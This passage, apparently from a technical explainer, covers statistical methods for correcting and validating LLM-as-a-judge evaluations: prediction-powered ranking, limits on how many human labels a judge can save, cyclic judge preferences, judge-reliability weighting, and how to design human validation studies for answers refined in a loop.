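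*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead models the two kinds of error separately. In the table, the judge approves 98 of the 116 revisions that people prefer (84%) and 42 of the 84 that they don't (50%). If the true win rate is w, the judge's win rate is 0.84w + 0.50(1 − w). Setting this equal to 0.70 again gives a true win rate of about 58%.

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) extends the correction from one win rate to a full ranking. The method estimates every model's win rate against the others, with a joint margin of error, and then gives each model a range of possible places. If one of six versions is clearly better than R2 and three are clearly worse, R2's range is second to third place. For large samples, the ranges for all models contain the true places with a probability the user chooses, such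 as 95%.

One study used Chatbot Arena votes to test a method that corrects GPT-4's ranking of 12 chatbots with human comparisons. The standard was a ranking based on 6,336 human comparisons. When GPT-4 made all the comparisons, the most likely place was wrong for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding 990 human comparisons, 15 for each pair of models, reduced that to 3. GPT-4's uncorrected ranges of possible places were narrower than the corrected ones but wrong more often.

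### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, the best weighting is worth about as much as 29 extra human labels, which is a poor return on 2,000 verdicts. More verdicts would hardly help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes-or-no verdicts on random samples, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

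$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.138, so the limit is 1.16. An unlimited supply of verdicts from this judge would make 200 human labels worth 232.

Their best-known result, for strong models, is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels. For a refinement loop, the score is the share of questions on which people prefer the revision. If that share is 90% and the judge agrees with people 85% of the time, the judge's errors (15%) are more common than the cases in which the original is better (10%), so its verdicts are a poor guide to those cases. The opening example falls outside this result because its agreement rate of 70% is higher than its win rate of 58%,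 but the general limit of 1.16 that applies there is far stricter than a factor of two.

If people like two versions equally and the judge errs equally often in each direction, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. In that case, 85% agreement nearly doubles the value of each label, while 70% agreement, which Zheng and colleagues found for models of similar strength, adds only 19%. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of each label for some models but never fully doubled it. Judges that give a probability instead of a plain verdict save somewhat more labels.

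The paper also shows that a high agreement rate guarantees little. If a judge agrees with people 70% of the time, its win rate could still be off by as much as 30 points in either direction. The random judge described earlier agrees with people 82% of the time and has an unbiased win rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, because its verdicts carry no information about which revisions are better.

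The limit doesn't apply in the same form when people label the most informative pairs instead of a random sample, and a judge can save more labels where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. But choosing pairs based on earlier results requires its own formulas. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most corrections assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, and develops a correction for rankings that doesn't need this assumption.

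### Preferences that go round in circles

A ranking also assumes that the judge's verdicts fit into an order. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AlpacaEval by taking three models at a time and counting how often the judge's verdicts on one instruction formed a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent in this way on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%, regardless of the gap in quality. Ignoring ties, choosing at random for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than chance.

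Position bias caused many of the cycles, but some remained among verdicts that didn't depend on the order of the answers. Changing the prompt helped little. A checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly, while step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) therefore addresses the problem in the training data for judges. People's preferences may also form cycles, so a judge without cycles would not necessarily agree with people more closely.

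The verdicts on 20 models, averaged over all the instructions, contained no cycles, but the win rates didn't fit a single scale of strength. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Such small mismatches matter when every model faces the same opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by win rate against a single opponent, using each of the 20 as the opponent once, and only four models kept the same place in every ranking. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths brought the ranking closer to the human one on Chatbot Arena. With a correction for length, Kendall's tau rose from 0.821 to 0.863, so the number of model pairs ordered differently from the human ranking fell from 17 to 13 out of 190.

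Comparing every draft with R0 has the same weakness, and using R1 as the baseline might produce a different order. With six versions, comparing all 15 pairs is practical for a language model judge, if not for people.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

When several judges vote, a plain Bradley–Terry model treats them all as equally good. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, a different team, add a reliability γ_k for each judge k:

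$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j))}$$

If one version is 1 unit stronger than another, a judge with reliability γ = 2 prefers it 88% of the time, while a judge with γ = 0.2 prefers it only 55% of the time. The method estimates strengths and reliabilities together from the judges' verdicts, without human labels, and gives less weight to judges that barely distinguish good answers from bad ones.

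On Chatbot Arena data with ten judges and 20 models, weighting the judges instead of counting them equally raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.9699 to 0.9955 (Spearman's, which compares places instead of pairs). It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where people had ranked it. In simulations, the confidence intervals of the model that counts judges equally contained the true strengths less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around estimates that stayed wrong.

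Without human labels, though, this method can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, as UDA can. If most of them favour longer answers, the method will treat a judge that ignores length as unreliable and give it less weight. In a refinement loop, it could give the most weight to the judges that overrate revisions most consistently.

### What a validation study of refined answers needs

Each version needs its own human labels, because the judge's error can change from round to round, as it did in Pan and colleagues' study of essays. Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's bias can differ widely between models and has to be estimated separately for each one. Chatzi and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the answers come from a fixed distribution, but a loop that rewrites answers to raise a judge's score is meant to change that distribution.

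Suppose R1's win rate against R0 is 60% according to a judge and 58% according to people. For R5, the judge's figure is 84% and the human figure is 57%. A developer who measured the judge's error on R1 and subtracted those 2 points from every figure would report 82% for R5, which is 25 points too high.

People should judge answers to a random sample of the questions that the ranking is meant to cover. The sample should stay the same every round so that changes in question difficulty don't affect the results. People should compare each version with both the original answer (R0) and the version just before it, since every version can beat the previous one and the last can still lose to the original. If the judge decides which revisions to keep, people should also label the rejected ones, to find out how many good revisions it discarded.

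Raters should work blind, with the answers in random order, and no rater should see the same question at two different rounds. At least 100 pairs should have three or more raters each, which is enough to measure how much people agree and usually enough for Omar and colleagues' test. The judge must work under the same conditions as in the loop. If its prompt there includes the earlier dialogue, the validation prompt must include it too, or the validation will test a different setup from the one in use.

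Estimating a win rate of 58% with a 95% margin of error of 5 points takes about 375 human labels, or about 330 when combined with the 2,000 verdicts from the earlier example. Comparing each of five revisions with R0 at that precision takes between 1,600 and 1,900 labels. Results for different versions of the same answer are not independent because they share a question, so the margin of error for a difference between rounds should come from resampling whole questions instead of single pairs.

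Developers should also keep the labels for correcting the judge separate from those for choosing it or improving its prompt. A judge whose prompt was tuned on 200 pairs will tend to agree with people more on those pairs than on new ones, so a correction estimated from them will be too small. If the writing model then trains on the judge's verdicts, or the loop starts using a new criticism prompt, the answers will change and the estimate of the judge's error may no longer hold.
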